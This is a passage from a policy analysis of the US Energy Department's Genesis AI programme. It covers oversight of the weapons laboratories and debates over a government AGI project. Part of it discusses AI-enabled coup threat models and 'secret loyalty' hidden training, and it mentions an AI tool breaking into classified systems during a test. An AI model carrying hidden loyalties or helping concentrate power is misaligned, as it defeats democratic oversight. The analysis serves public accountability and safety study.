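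The pause's bigger weakness is its informality. DOE's nuclear rules are severe, but they include written criteria and a public notice when the secretary classifies private work. Cleared staff can challenge a decision and appeal if they get no answer, and members of the public can propose that DOE declassify something. Nobody has published comparable terms for the NSA's request. VandeHei reports that the agency also reviews unreleased models and sometimes slows them, "like a secret regulatory regime". VandeHei considers the government's handling of the encryption problem smart, and it may have been, but outsiders have no document to judge it against.

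### What secrecy protects and what it costs

Secrecy is more useful for model weights than it was for bomb designs, because a thief needs only computers to use stolen weights, whereas a country that steals a warhead design still needs plutonium, factories and years of work. A similar argument supports hiding the exact prompts that draw weapons advice from a model, or an attack on encryption that banks still use, since outsiders could exploit either at once and a leak cannot be undone.

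Classification leaves fewer people able to find mistakes. Warren's opinion notes, in making a different point, that French physicists in the late 1930s left part of the chain reaction out of their equations. No other physicist noticed for about a year, even though scientists in several countries were working on the same problem. A small group of cleared staff could miss an error in a classified model for much longer. If they did find one, they might be unable to describe it to the AI researchers who could explain it. Cryptographers have the same concern about secrecy, so they trust a code only after many people have tried and failed to break it.

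Much of what outsiders need to check a model, such as its error rates on unclassified problems, would be of little use to a thief. The secrets worth keeping also differ in how much protection they need and for how long. A warhead design can be dangerous for decades, but the weights of a leading model may be ordinary within two years. DOE reviews its classification guides at least every five years, which is too slow for AI. When it classifies a model, it could instead set a date for deciding whether the model still needs to be secret.

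## Who can inspect and correct the programme

Secrecy law keeps much of the weapons laboratories' work from the public, but several official bodies can inspect it. Although none of them works mainly on AI, each can examine the parts of Genesis that involve its own subject, such as spending, nuclear safety or pollution.

| Body | What it can do | Access to classified work |
|---|---|---|
| Congressional committees | Pass laws, grant or refuse money, summon officials | Members by virtue of their office, staff with clearances |
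| Government Accountability Office (GAO) | Audit DOE for Congress and publish recommendations | Cleared staff |
| DOE's inspector general | Audit and investigate DOE and its contractors, and demand documents | Cleared staff |
| Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board | Inspect nuclear facilities in the weapons complex and advise the energy secretary | Cleared staff |
| Federal courts | Stop unlawful acts and order the release of records | Judges can read secret documents in private |
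| Environmental review | Make DOE study a project's effects before building | The public sees only the unclassified part |
| State and local governments | Enforce some rules on waste, air and water | Very little |

### Congress and the hearing of December 2025

In Congress, the House Science Committee oversees DOE's civilian research, the armed services committees write the laws for NNSA, and the appropriations committees set both budgets. The eight NNSA challenges are therefore largely outside the remit of the House Science Committee, which questioned Gil about Genesis on 10 December 2025. The president's fiscal 2027 request would give NNSA $32.8 billion of DOE's $53.9 billion, or 61%, according to the committee's *An Overview of the Department of Energy's Fiscal Year 2027 Budget Request*.

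Gil was the only witness at the hearing. Deborah Ross, the senior Democrat on the energy subcommittee, supported the mission but doubted that it was feasible while the administration was ending or freezing billions of dollars of DOE projects. Zhang (2025) reports in *Genesis Mission Starting to Take Shape* that Ross also objected to a proposed 7% cut to the Office of Science. Nimitz Tech (2025), a newsletter that summarised the hearing, reports that Gil said he had played no part in the cancellations. When another Democrat, Suzanne Bonamici, asked for the documents behind them, he promised only to pass on the request.

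Jeff Hurd, a Republican, asked how Congress should judge success. Gil named computing capacity, the size and quality of datasets, the models' ability to solve problems, and whether scientists adopt the models. Only problem-solving ability comes close to measuring science. Gil also suggested checking progress every quarter, which would be an improvement on an annual report that does not have to be published.

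Gil's clearest answer was on privacy. MeriTalk, a government technology news site, reports that he promised to treat models like the data used to train them. DOE could share a model trained on public data but could not give a private company one containing classified information. Gil added that Genesis would use many specialised models instead of a single general one, so that secrets from one field would not leak into another. This rule is sound for models the laboratories train themselves, but it helps less with the general-purpose commercial models the Platform now offers, because an agent using one of them can combine material from several fields.

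Democrats Bill Foster and April McClain DeLaney urged Gil not to limit the partnerships to a select group of companies, and he agreed. DOE named its first 24 partners eight days later, and by November 2026 the consortium had about 70 members, according to Wilkinson. Suhas Subramanyam, whose Virginia district has many data centres, complained that households were paying for the centres' power lines. Gil responded mostly by discussing nuclear and fusion energy, including a plan for fusion plants in the early 2030s, which will not lower household bills soon.

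Scott Franklin, a Republican, asked who was accountable for the whole mission, and Gil named himself. Congress can question Gil about the civilian work, but he does not control NNSA's staff, so it would have to call Wright or the NNSA administrator about weapons work.

Wright did not appear before the House Science Committee until 10 June 2026, 16 months after he took office. Zoe Lofgren, the committee's senior Democrat, had complained about his absence the previous December. He had testified on the budget to a Senate committee on 21 April, according to Hill Heat's *Budget Request for the Department of Energy for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026). Both hearings covered the whole department. On 1 October Lofgren was still demanding overdue answers about cancelled awards, according to the House Science Committee Democrats' *Lofgren Demands Answers to Overdue Oversight Requests Regarding DOE Award Terminations*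 (2026). As the minority party, the Democrats can send such letters but normally can't issue a subpoena.

### What Congress could write into law

Part of Genesis already rests on a statute. According to Hill Heat's *Review of the Department of Energy Re-organization* (2025), Section 50404 of the 2025 tax and spending law provided the $150 million for AI models. On 2 December 2025, three House Republicans introduced a bill to give the whole executive order the force of law. AIP's *Growth, Energy, and National Excellence through Science, Innovation, and Security (GENESIS) Act* lists no Democratic co-sponsors, and BillTrack50, a legislation tracker, records no action since the bill was referred to the House Science Committee that same day.

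The bill has two sections, one giving its title and one adopting the order. It would protect Genesis from a future president but keep the order's gaps on the annual report and on accidents and misuse.

Spending bills are a more promising route. Congress often attaches requests for reports and briefings to them, and agencies usually comply because they will need money again next year. The House Appropriations Committee (2026) reported its energy bill on 22 May, but neither that bill nor the Senate draft was law by early December, so any reporting duties in them were not yet in force.

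Congress has a strong bargaining position. Gil told Wilkinson that he had "no bigger priority in my life than Congress". In return for funding, appropriators could ask for the annual report and a single figure for NNSA's total spending on AI. That figure would be useful because the money comes from several sources. For instance, MeriTalk reports that the day before the 2025 hearing, NNSA said it would receive more than $28 million from a government-wide fund for modernising technology.

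### The auditors

GAO works for Congress, so DOE can't choose what GAO examines, but GAO can't make DOE act on its findings. Its most relevant recent work concerns the federal staff who supervise the laboratories' contractors. In October 2026, GAO found that staff losses had more than erased NNSA's recent hiring gains and had led the agency to cut back its oversight of nuclear material security (reported in Newhouse 2026, *Oversight of nuclear material security cut back due to civil service reductions*). With too few staff to maintain that oversight, NNSA will probably also struggle to check how contractors use language models.

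GAO is also about to get a new head for a 15-year term. The U.S. Senate's *Nominations in Committee (Civilian)* lists Eric Ueland's nomination as received on 16 November. Ueland joined the White House budget office in Trump's second term. GAO regularly rules on whether that office has withheld money unlawfully, so senators have good reason to ask how independent he would be.

DOE's inspector general works inside the department but reports to Congress as well as to the secretary. The office could check things that outsiders can't, such as whether staff sent laboratory data to an unapproved AI service or whether a company kept the data. But the inspector general has little job security, which weakens the office. Trump dismissed the inspector general, Teri Donaldson, in January 2025, along with more than a dozen counterparts at other agencies. A federal judge later ruled that several of the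 other inspectors general had been dismissed unlawfully, but did not reinstate them.

### The nuclear safety board

Congress created the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board in 1988, after revelations of reckless practices at weapons plants. The board has no authority over buildings that hold only computers, so it does not oversee Venado. But if a model helps write the safety analysis for a plutonium building, as one Genesis challenge proposes, the board can examine that analysis.

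The Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board (DNFSB) should have five members but has had only one, Patricia Lee, since 18 October 2025. Her term ends in October 2027, according to Nuclear News' *DNFSB’s Summers ends board tenure, extending agency’s loss of quorum* (2025). The Exchange Monitor's *DOE still restricting access to federal nuclear defense safety watchdog* reported that she was still the only member in July 2026, and the Senate's list in mid-November had no nominee for the board. The Spokesman-Review, a Washington state newspaper, cited a GAO warning that the board could give DOE only nonbinding advice after a year without three members. The board was due to reach that point in January 2026.

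Even a full board can't give orders. DOE rejected the board's 2019 recommendation on the tritium facilities at Savannah River. But the secretary has to answer a formal recommendation in public, and can more easily ignore a letter from a single member.

DOE has also restricted what the board can see. By law the secretary must provide "prompt and unfettered access" to whatever the board considers necessary, and may refuse only people who lack a clearance or don't need the information for their duties. On 10 March 2026 two senior DOE officials signed a memorandum stating that the secretary can also refuse if a matter is outside the board's jurisdiction. Lee objected in a letter to Wright on 29 April that listed a dozen unmet requests (Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, 2026). The board asked for a reply within 30 days and did not get one.

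In July the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board (2026) told Congress that DOE had explicitly refused eight requests in six months, and called its access problems the worst in its history. The refusals covered:

- NNSA's regular call with its sites about safety and operations;
- the technical reviews behind two permanent exemptions from nuclear safety rules at Pantex, the Texas plant that assembles warheads;
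- meetings and schedules for subcritical experiments in Nevada, which test plutonium without a nuclear explosion;
- meetings on infrastructure plans, and several routine reports that NNSA withheld or sent with redactions.

NNSA had also paused its help with a review of the electrical testers that technicians use on nuclear explosives. The dispute over Nevada was continuing in late November, according to *Here's why a top safety watchdog can't get full access* (Neugeboren, 2026).

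The law leaves it to the board to judge what it needs, and an inspector who sees only what the inspected agency considers relevant will miss problems the agency has overlooked. DOE has some grounds for its refusals, because the board's authority covers only defence nuclear facilities and officials need some room to discuss drafts before they decide. But after an earlier dispute, Congress directed the two sides in 2021 to write an agreement on access, and Lee says many of the refusals are inconsistent with it.

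The Los Alamos Study Group's *Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board Chronicles Concerns Regarding Lack of Access* (2026) says the board cannot do its job, which goes further than Lee's report that it could not carry out some reviews. Still, the timing is bad for Genesis because DOE is rewriting its nuclear safety rules and has stopped using the system through which the board commented on drafts. Edwards (2026), in *DOE Updates National Lab Operating Directives*, reports that the department revised its laboratory directives in August to streamline oversight. The Arms Control Association's *The Erosion of Independent Health and Safety Oversight* (2026) says another effort, Project Velocity, appears intended to weaken safety rules for weapons production. If DOE introduces AI-written safety analyses now, the board will have to learn the new rules and the new method at once, with one member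 and incomplete information.

### Tri-Valley CAREs on Livermore

Tri-Valley CAREs, a group that has long campaigned against nuclear weapons work at Livermore, published an analysis of the laboratory's part in Genesis after the July awards. Livermore leads ten small Phase I projects and takes part in 19 others. The projects it leads include work on laser experiments, fusion targets, new materials and autonomous experimental systems.

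Tri-Valley CAREs complains that Livermore has not disclosed how much each project will receive, which buildings it will use, or whether it needs new equipment or construction. The laboratory also has not explained how the projects will affect energy and water use, hazardous materials and waste. The group wants DOE to publish all this before work starts, along with the names of the companies involved and any links to classified programmes.

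Some of these worries are out of proportion to the projects. At the advertised maximum of $750,000 each, the ten that Livermore leads would cost $7.5 million in total, too little to pay for a major new building. The group also argues that the laboratory's AI work must be mostly about weapons because weapons account for roughly 89% of its requested budget. That is a fair guess about Livermore as a whole, but NNSA did not issue the call that led to the July awards. The group is more convincing when it says that civilian projects can strengthen the people, machines and models that weapons work relies on. Its basic request for each project's budget and location is modest.

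The group's analysis of safety paperwork is more persuasive. An AI tool could overlook a hazard, rely on outdated records or summarise a requirement wrongly. In a building with plutonium or high explosives, the tool's output may determine what protective equipment a worker wears or whether a job goes ahead. The group gives no example of this happening at Livermore, but it describes a plausible way for an accident to start.

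In production planning, the group is concerned that tools that schedule experiments and shorten the gaps between them could put pressure on staff to run more work than a site can handle, because a model that schedules for speed may not account for maintenance, staffing, waste handling or another job in the same area. The group adds that weapons work could speed up while public meetings and environmental reviews stay as slow and limited as they are now.

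DOE and Livermore both accept that people must oversee AI systems and validate their results. At the 2025 hearing, Gil said that experts would select the training data and supervise model development, and that laboratory experiments would test the models' predictions. This approach suits a model that predicts the strength of an alloy, but not a safety analysis, which nobody can test by waiting for an accident. Tri-Valley CAREs asks for written rules on when staff may use AI, independent verification, a record of uncertainty, and someone accountable for wrong recommendations. DOE could adopt all four without revealing secrets, and the safety board could then check whether the laboratories followed them.

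### Environmental review and the expansion of Los Alamos

The National Environmental Policy Act of 1970 requires federal agencies to study a major project's environmental effects and consider alternatives before committing to it. The Act can delay a project but can't forbid it. Most Genesis research will probably never trigger a full study, because small grants and new software rarely do. New buildings, power lines and data centres are more likely to need one.

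Courts have enforced the Act against the weapons complex. In September 2024 a federal judge in South Carolina ruled that DOE and NNSA had not properly studied the alternatives to making plutonium cores at both Los Alamos and Savannah River. Tri-Valley CAREs was among the groups that sued. In a settlement the following January, NNSA agreed to a nationwide study with public hearings, though preparations at Los Alamos could continue.

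Such cases have since become harder to win. In May 2025 the Supreme Court told judges to defer heavily to agencies on what a review should cover, and that summer DOE replaced most of its binding rules for reviews with guidance. Secrecy is another obstacle. In 1981 the Supreme Court held that the Navy did not have to publish a study of nuclear weapons storage in Hawaii if the information was classified.

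The growth in computing at Los Alamos has already met local opposition, though the two main disputes began before Genesis. In one, NNSA planned a power line of about 14 miles, partly because its supercomputers need more electricity. The route crosses the Caja del Rio, a plateau near Santa Fe that nearby Pueblos hold sacred, and Pueblo leaders and conservation groups objected.

The other dispute is over a $1.25 billion computing centre that Los Alamos and the University of Michigan announced in 2024. Residents of Ypsilanti Township objected to the power and water it would use and to the laboratory's weapons work, and the township's trustees publicly opposed it in 2025. But they had little power to stop it, because Michigan's public universities generally don't need local zoning approval.

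States have more power than towns, mainly over pollution. New Mexico's environment department issues the hazardous waste permit for Los Alamos, inspects the site and can fine DOE. It can't regulate most radioactive material, which federal law reserves for DOE. A state can therefore delay the building that houses a computer, but it has almost no say over how the computer is used, because a waste permit doesn't cover what a model does.

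### What disclosure law can extract

The best recent example of forced disclosure concerns the Pentagon's deals with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. The Intercept, a news site, obtained more than 400 pages on the deals by suing under the Freedom of Information Act, with help from a nonprofit, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology. The companies had signed in July 2025, and the public saw the terms 14 months later, when Biddle (2026) reported on them in *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal*.

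Many pages were heavily redacted, but the documents still revealed much more than the official announcements. All four agreements provide for the military and the company to share information with each other. They also describe a closer partnership than a software sale, with the companies building prototypes for uses that include combat and intelligence. One document covers OpenAI's work on classified networks, and the government had yet to produce the equivalents for the other three companies.

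If the Pentagon can release part of a contract for a classified deployment, DOE will find it hard to argue that every line of the OpenAI agreement for Los Alamos's Venado supercomputer is secret. No comparable DOE contracts appear to be public, and it is unclear whether anyone has sued to obtain them.

AI contracts would be harder to obtain under the Freedom of Information Act from DOE than from the Pentagon. The Pentagon signed its contracts itself, but at Los Alamos the company that runs the laboratory may have signed instead. The Act covers the records of government agencies, and DOE's standard contracts let laboratory operators keep some purchasing and licensing records as their own property. The Genesis memoranda should be easier to obtain because DOE is a party to them. The department could still withhold commercial secrets, but it would have to justify each redaction to a judge.

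### Compared with a private developer

Moving AI work from a company into a national laboratory puts it under the oversight of most of the bodies in the table. Congress does not vote on a company's research budget, and GAO has no general right to audit it. A company can also hire whom it likes, while laboratory staff need clearances for secret work. If a model helps to run a nuclear facility, an inspector has a legal right to see the paperwork, although DOE is currently resisting this.

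Private developers face other checks. California's SB 53, enacted in 2025, requires the largest developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks, report serious safety incidents to the state, and protect employees who raise concerns. The law does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a developer's federal contract, so an agreement with a weapons laboratory could override some of these duties. Customers can sue a company or leave it, and investors can force it to disclose problems.

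The biggest loss in putting a model on a classified network may be the outside testers. When a company releases a model publicly, journalists, academics and hobbyists find its faults within days and publish them. Only cleared users can use a copy on a classified network, and if it gives bad advice about plutonium, they can report it to a manager, the inspector general or a member of Congress but can't post it online.

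## Whether frontier AI should be housed in the weapons laboratories

Los Alamos already runs a copy of a commercial model, and NNSA has tested Claude for nuclear risk, but private companies still build the strongest models and decide who may use them. Some people want the government to take over or at least direct that work. They usually cite the Manhattan Project as a precedent, which makes the weapons laboratories an obvious place to put the work.

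### The calls for a government project

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known forecast of such a takeover in June 2024. In *IV. The Project*, part of his essay series *Situational Awareness*, he predicted that by 2027 or 2028 the US government would have some form of project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which usually means AI that matches people at nearly all intellectual work. He expected a few hundred researchers to move to a secure site, the leading companies to merge their efforts more or less voluntarily, and Congress to provide trillions of dollars for chips and power.

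Aschenbrenner expected the companies to work for the government under contract, much as Boeing and Lockheed Martin work for the Pentagon, rather than be nationalised. He presented all this mainly as a prediction, but he also argued that there was no better option and that starting early would be safer than starting late.

Five months later, the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, called for a "Manhattan Project-like program" for "racing to and acquiring" AGI. The proposal is the first item in the *Comprehensive List of the Commission's 2024 Recommendations* (2024). The commission suggested long-term contracts for AI, cloud and data-centre companies. It also wanted the defence secretary to give the project a "DX" rating, which requires suppliers to fill its orders ahead of almost all others.

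The recommendation gives DOE no role. It also has no provisions on safety, security or oversight, a serious omission in a plan to build something smarter than any human. A year later the commission was urging Congress to fund a quantum technology initiative, according to Breaking Defense's *Congress should establish, fund new quantum tech initiative to beat China* (2025).

Neither proposal, then, gives a reason to choose the laboratories in particular. Such a reason would have to be something the laboratories can do better than a company or another agency.

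### Guarding the weights

Aschenbrenner thinks security alone justifies a government project. He argues that foreign spies will want the weights of the strongest models, that a private company probably can't keep out a determined state, and that only the government can supply the necessary vetting, monitoring and physical protection. The weapons laboratories have armed guards, cleared staff, isolated networks and eighty years of security experience.

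The laboratories' security record is less reassuring than their physical defenses. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at wartime Los Alamos, gave the Soviet Union the design of the plutonium bomb. Classified networks also look weaker now than they did in 2024. In June 2026 Senator Mark Warner told a hearing that, according to the head of the NSA, an AI tool "broke into almost all of our classified systems, not in weeks but in hours". The tool was Anthropic's Mythos, according to the Winnipeg Free Press article *Anthropic’s Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says*. This was a test, and Warner did not single out DOE's networks, but it still weakens the case that government systems are a safe place for model weights.

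Even perfect security at a laboratory would protect only the copy of a model held there. OpenAI kept o3's weights in commercial data centres to serve its customers while Los Alamos guarded its own copy. To make a leading model secret, the government would have to bring every copy into the laboratories, and the developer could no longer sell the model to the public.

The government could instead provide strong security to several companies or require them to have it. Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, thinks this could work. Its researchers note in *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) that a single project would have fewer systems to defend but would attract more serious attacks, perhaps earlier. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), based on a year of work and more than 100 interviews with specialists, including special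 forces operators, warns that a national project "wouldn't be easy" to set up and secure.

The security argument therefore applies well to a copy that few people use, such as the one on Venado, or to a model fine-tuned on weapons data. It is much weaker for a model that a company trains in its own data centres and sells to millions of people.

### Knowledge of weapons and of AI

The laboratories have a stronger claim to expertise, at least on nuclear weapons, where few people elsewhere could judge a model's answers. Their claim is weaker on biology, because many scientists outside government can recognise a dangerous answer, and on hacking, where the NSA is the more obvious choice to examine a model.

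However, NNSA can test a model without housing it or running its development. It tested Claude while Anthropic continued to build and sell it. NNSA does need access to each new model before release, but an agreement or a law could guarantee that. The argument from expertise therefore supports a permanent testing programme, but not a transfer of the models.

Another argument is that the government needs technical knowledge of its own. Officials who only buy AI have to rely on the sellers to explain it. Scientists who have trained large models can tell whether a company's account of a risk or a safeguard is plausible. The government is short of such people. The Commerce Department's AI testing centre, the successor to the AI Safety Institute, is tiny, has no permanent leader and has stopped publishing its research, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026).

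This may be the best argument for giving DOE a larger role in frontier AI. But Oak Ridge and Argonne could build the same knowledge, and their staff can publish most of what they learn. Los Alamos, Livermore and Sandia are needed only when the work involves nuclear secrets.

### Who would be in command

Aschenbrenner's other main argument is that no company's chief executive should command superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than people. He expects it to be the most powerful weapon in the world, and democracies put their armed forces under elected governments. He points out that the US military could already seize power if it wanted to, but that laws, courts and generals who refuse illegal orders prevent this. He adds that nobody proposes giving private companies nuclear arsenals as a further safeguard.

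He is right that a chief executive should not make such decisions alone. DOE also suits the argument better than the Pentagon does, because civilians have run the nuclear laboratories since 1947. But outsiders must also be able to check what those civilians do, and several of the bodies that could inspect the laboratories are short of members, staff or access.

The comparison with nuclear weapons also fails in one important respect, because an AI system, unlike a warhead, might replace a general who refuses to use it. Aschenbrenner himself notes that a company plotting a coup might not need its employees' cooperation, because AI would by then be doing most of their work. For the same reason, a president might not need the cooperation of the civil service.

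Forethought has developed this worry furthest. If one Western project replaced several, its 2024 note argues, three things would change:

- Rival developers, who have both the skill to detect misconduct and a reason to expose it, would disappear.
- The project would not need to sell its best models to keep up with competitors, so everyone else would have weaker AI.
- The project and the government would grow closer, because a president has only so much attention to divide among developers.

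Those conditions would make a coup easier. The project's leaders could keep the strongest systems for themselves, and fewer outside experts could discover a "secret loyalty", which is hidden training that makes a model serve one person. In a separate report on AI-enabled coups, published in April 2025, Forethought argues that people who seize power have always needed the help of many others, such as soldiers and officials, and that AI could remove this need.

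Forethought concludes that a single project is "probably net bad" but stresses how uncertain this is. Its note lists several ways the conclusion could be wrong. For example, the government might be able to secure one project but not several.

Some people who worry more about losing control of AI than about dictatorship reach the opposite conclusion. Every project that builds a very capable system runs a separate risk that the system will be dangerous, so they want as few projects as possible. They also expect one large bureaucracy to move more slowly than several competing companies. A slower pace would be an advantage, but the commission wanted the project to race.

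Several authors have tried to design a project that could be trusted. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) proposes that Congress give a board of technical experts the legal power to block the training of new models. A team independent of the staff who manage the risks would estimate the probability of catastrophe at each stage. Forethought suggests limiting the project to initial training and safety tests, and requiring it to share models nearly as capable as its best with companies that could adapt and sell them. Aschenbrenner wants Congress to be involved from the start and the Senate to confirm key officials.

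These are good ideas, but Forethought asks what would stop a very powerful project from ignoring them. The nuclear safety board is a discouraging precedent, because DOE has refused it information despite its legal right of access. A board for AI would oversee a far more powerful organisation and would need powers that the nuclear board lacks.

### Secrecy and weapons priorities

Critics of the laboratories also expect secrecy to spread from weapons research to all the work around it. Officials risk prosecution for releasing a nuclear secret but are rarely penalized for withholding a harmless result. Researchers who build on classified results have to classify much of their own work.

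The evidence so far is mixed. The Genesis terms push funded teams to share their models, but Los Alamos has published no error rates for o3.

The government can also keep AI work secret outside the laboratories. In 2026 the White House withheld its entire framework for testing commercial models, and did not need the Atomic Energy Act to do so. A later president could publish that framework in a day, but Restricted Data under the Act stays secret until officials formally declassify it.

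Weapons work could also crowd out other research. Researchers doing unclassified work at Los Alamos have already lost the use of Venado because of it. The operators of a shared computer have to rank its users, and warhead work has deadlines that a study of fusion materials usually lacks.

Aschenbrenner replies that civilian uses follow military ones. Boeing built bombers for the government and then used the technology in the 707 airliner, and nuclear power followed the bomb. But Boeing remained a private company that could sell to airlines, while private companies could not own nuclear reactors until Congress changed the law in 1954, nine years after the war. A delay that long would do great harm in the case of AI, which doctors, programmers and scientists already use. A project on the Boeing model would avoid the delay, but most of the work would then stay in the companies' buildings.

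### How rivals might respond

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) argues that a Manhattan Project for AI would be dangerous because of how other countries would react. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang founded the data company Scale AI.

"Superintelligence Strategy" argues that a country can't hide a giant data centre for long. If China believed that one would give the United States lasting dominance, or that the Americans would lose control of what they built, it would have a strong reason to act first. It could spy on the project, sabotage it or, in the extreme case, attack the data centre. The paper calls this situation "mutual assured AI malfunction", after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. It recommends instead that governments deter one another from bids for superintelligence,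 keep chips and model weights away from terrorists, and compete in ordinary ways such as making chips at home.

AI Frontiers' *Why Racing to Artificial Superintelligence Would Undermine America's National Security* draws the same lesson from history. The bomb gave the United States great influence, but the arms race that followed led to the Cuban Missile Crisis, during which President John F. Kennedy estimated the chance of war at between one in three and even. Forethought adds that China might respond by merging its AI projects, trying harder to steal model weights, or blockading Taiwan, which makes most advanced chips.

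These are all predictions, and Aschenbrenner draws nearly the opposite conclusion from similar fears. He thinks a large American lead would allow time to make the technology safe. Genesis does little to test either view, because a programme to calibrate microscopes and design reactors gives a rival little reason to attack.

The argument also applies to private developers. A Chinese official who feared American superintelligence would still fear it if OpenAI owned it. The attempt to dominate is the provocation, so the commission's talk of "racing" could do more harm than the choice of site. But a weapons laboratory would add the danger, identified by CSIS, that the United States might mistake a hack of AI computers there for an attack on its nuclear deterrent. That risk could deter attackers, but if it didn't, the consequences would be far worse than those of an attack on a private data centre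 in Texas.

### The government's other routes in 2026

While DOE was building its Platform, the administration found several ways to influence frontier AI without housing it. On 2 June 2026 Trump signed an order inviting developers to show the government their most capable models before release. It applies to "covered frontier models", those with advanced hacking abilities, according to Alston & Bird's *New Executive Order Promotes AI Innovation While Strengthening Cybersecurity Defenses*. The NSA runs the classified benchmarks, as Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) explains.

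The government can have a model for up to 30 days. BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026) notes that a May draft would have allowed 90 days, while some in the industry wanted 14. In BGR's reading, the 30 days come before the developer gives the model to other "trusted partners", who then get it before the public does. The public could therefore wait more than a month.

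The order gave the Treasury, the NSA and several other agencies 60 days to write the detailed framework (Washington Examiner, *Trump signs AI order creating voluntary system for early government access*, 2026). They finished on time, but the White House would not disclose what the framework contained, who had seen it or when companies would use it (Constantin, *The White House says its AI framework is done*, 2026). In October, *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) described the result as a "de facto" licensing system. It was still unclear which models the framework covered and whether companies could share them with foreign governments.

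Taking part is voluntary, but a developer would need some courage to refuse. Only ten days after the order, the government imposed export restrictions that made Anthropic withdraw two models. The stated reason was a security flaw, not a refusal to cooperate, but other companies could see how much the government can do to a developer it is unhappy with.

According to *As AI models break free, White House works with firms* (Tucker, 2026), the White House was also working with companies on secret safety measures in August. Lawmakers called the administration's approach "ad-hoc". Outsiders cannot check whether the measures are part of the unpublished framework or separate from it.

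On 4 October Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force, a task force led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. The announcement followed a meeting with the heads of the largest AI companies, according to CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"* (2026). The task force includes Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent (Carter, 2026, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*). Its job is to coordinate federal AI policy and to consult companies, consumers, public interest groups and religious organisations, among others.

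Clayton is a civilian, so the force meets the 1946 test of civilian control. But the director of national intelligence coordinates agencies that work mostly in secret, so that office is an odd choice for consulting the public.

| Route | Who leads | What the public can read | DOE's role |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genesis Mission | DOE | The order, funding calls and sample agreements | Leads |
| Vetting order of June 2026 | Treasury, the NSA and others | The order, but not the framework | Unclear |
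| Safety measures agreed with companies | White House | Almost nothing | Unclear |
| Super Intelligence Force | Director of national intelligence | Its leader, some members and its aims | Unclear |
| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act (a bill) | DOE | The full text | Would run compulsory tests |

Apart from Genesis, only the bill by Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, gives DOE a clear role. According to the law firm King & Spalding, DOE would evaluate advanced AI systems and developers would have to take part. This would make good use of the laboratories' expertise and leave the models with the companies. But DOE would be testing the products of companies whose free computing credits and software it depends on for Genesis, so Congress would need to separate the testers from the officials who manage those partnerships.

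### Whether rules prevent a takeover or prepare for one

Safety advocates who fear an unaccountable government project disagree about whether regulation makes one more likely. Supporters of early rules argue that if an AI disaster happened while officials had no tests, legal powers or expert staff, they would probably turn to the security agencies, which already have people, money and secrecy. Civilian rules, written calmly in advance, would give officials another option. Anthropic made a related argument in October 2024, warning that delay could lead to badly designed, knee-jerk regulation. Aschenbrenner's example of how governments behave in emergencies is the 2020 pandemic, when Congress went from inaction to spending trillions of dollars within weeks.

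Opponents of licensing argue that the office in charge would need the power to find out who is training which models, demand access and stop a release. They warn that a later president could put that office under an intelligence agency or use it to punish a disfavoured company. Jeremy Howard, an AI researcher, made a similar argument in a 2023 essay, saying that licensing and surveillance of models would concentrate power.

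The events of 2026 partly support both sides. Officials didn't need an AI law to restrict Anthropic's models or to ask for the pause in cryptography research, so blocking such a law offers little protection.

But control of a civilian body can also shift without a new law. Staff at the Commerce Department's testing centre now report informally to a White House office, according to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026). The Hawley–Blumenthal bill, as introduced in September 2025, also called for DOE to propose options for managing superintelligence, including possible nationalisation. Critics who see a testing programme as the first stage of a takeover can therefore cite the bill itself.

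The supporters of early rules have the better argument, provided Congress writes the rules and the public can read them. A company could challenge a published standard in court, which is very hard to do with a framework it may not have seen. It would also help if the agency doing the testing didn't use the same models for spying or weapons work, which counts against the NSA and, to some extent, NNSA. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), a response to the June order, similarly calls for verifiable evidence in place of "institutional faith".

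### What Genesis is evidence of

Genesis can look like the start of the project that Aschenbrenner predicted. The executive order invokes the Manhattan Project, the leading AI companies have signed up, and OpenAI's model weights arrived at Los Alamos with an armed escort. He also forecast contracts and joint ventures instead of nationalisation, which resembles what DOE has done.

The rest of Aschenbrenner's forecast does not match the current situation. Companies still compete, train their models in their own data centres and sell them to anyone. Their leading researchers have not moved to a secure site. He expected Congress to provide trillions of dollars, but the Senate's draft for 2027 offers Genesis less than half a billion dollars. The laboratories also lack the computers to train a leading model.

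Sokhansanj and Arnold describe Genesis as a science platform, and the awards support that description, since most went to university teams working on particular research problems. As Forethought notes, a government can be heavily involved in AI through contracts and partnerships without merging the developers into one project, and Genesis is involvement of that kind.

A programme that starts small may not stay small. Aschenbrenner recalls that the government first gave Enrico Fermi only $6,000 for his work on the chain reaction, and that officials then wasted much of the next two years. Genesis has also created things that a later takeover could use, including working relationships with every major developer and a tested way to bring a company's model weights into a classified site. Aschenbrenner's forecast runs to 2028, so it is too early to call it wrong.

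An exclusive government claim on a company's best model would be a more convincing sign of a takeover, as would a rule that its researchers need clearances, which the NSA is already considering for sensitive cryptography work. Most of the 2026 evidence for Aschenbrenner's forecast comes from the NSA, the Treasury and the White House, and very little from DOE. If the government took control of a frontier developer, it would probably begin at the company's own data centres, because the laboratories have nowhere to put the work.
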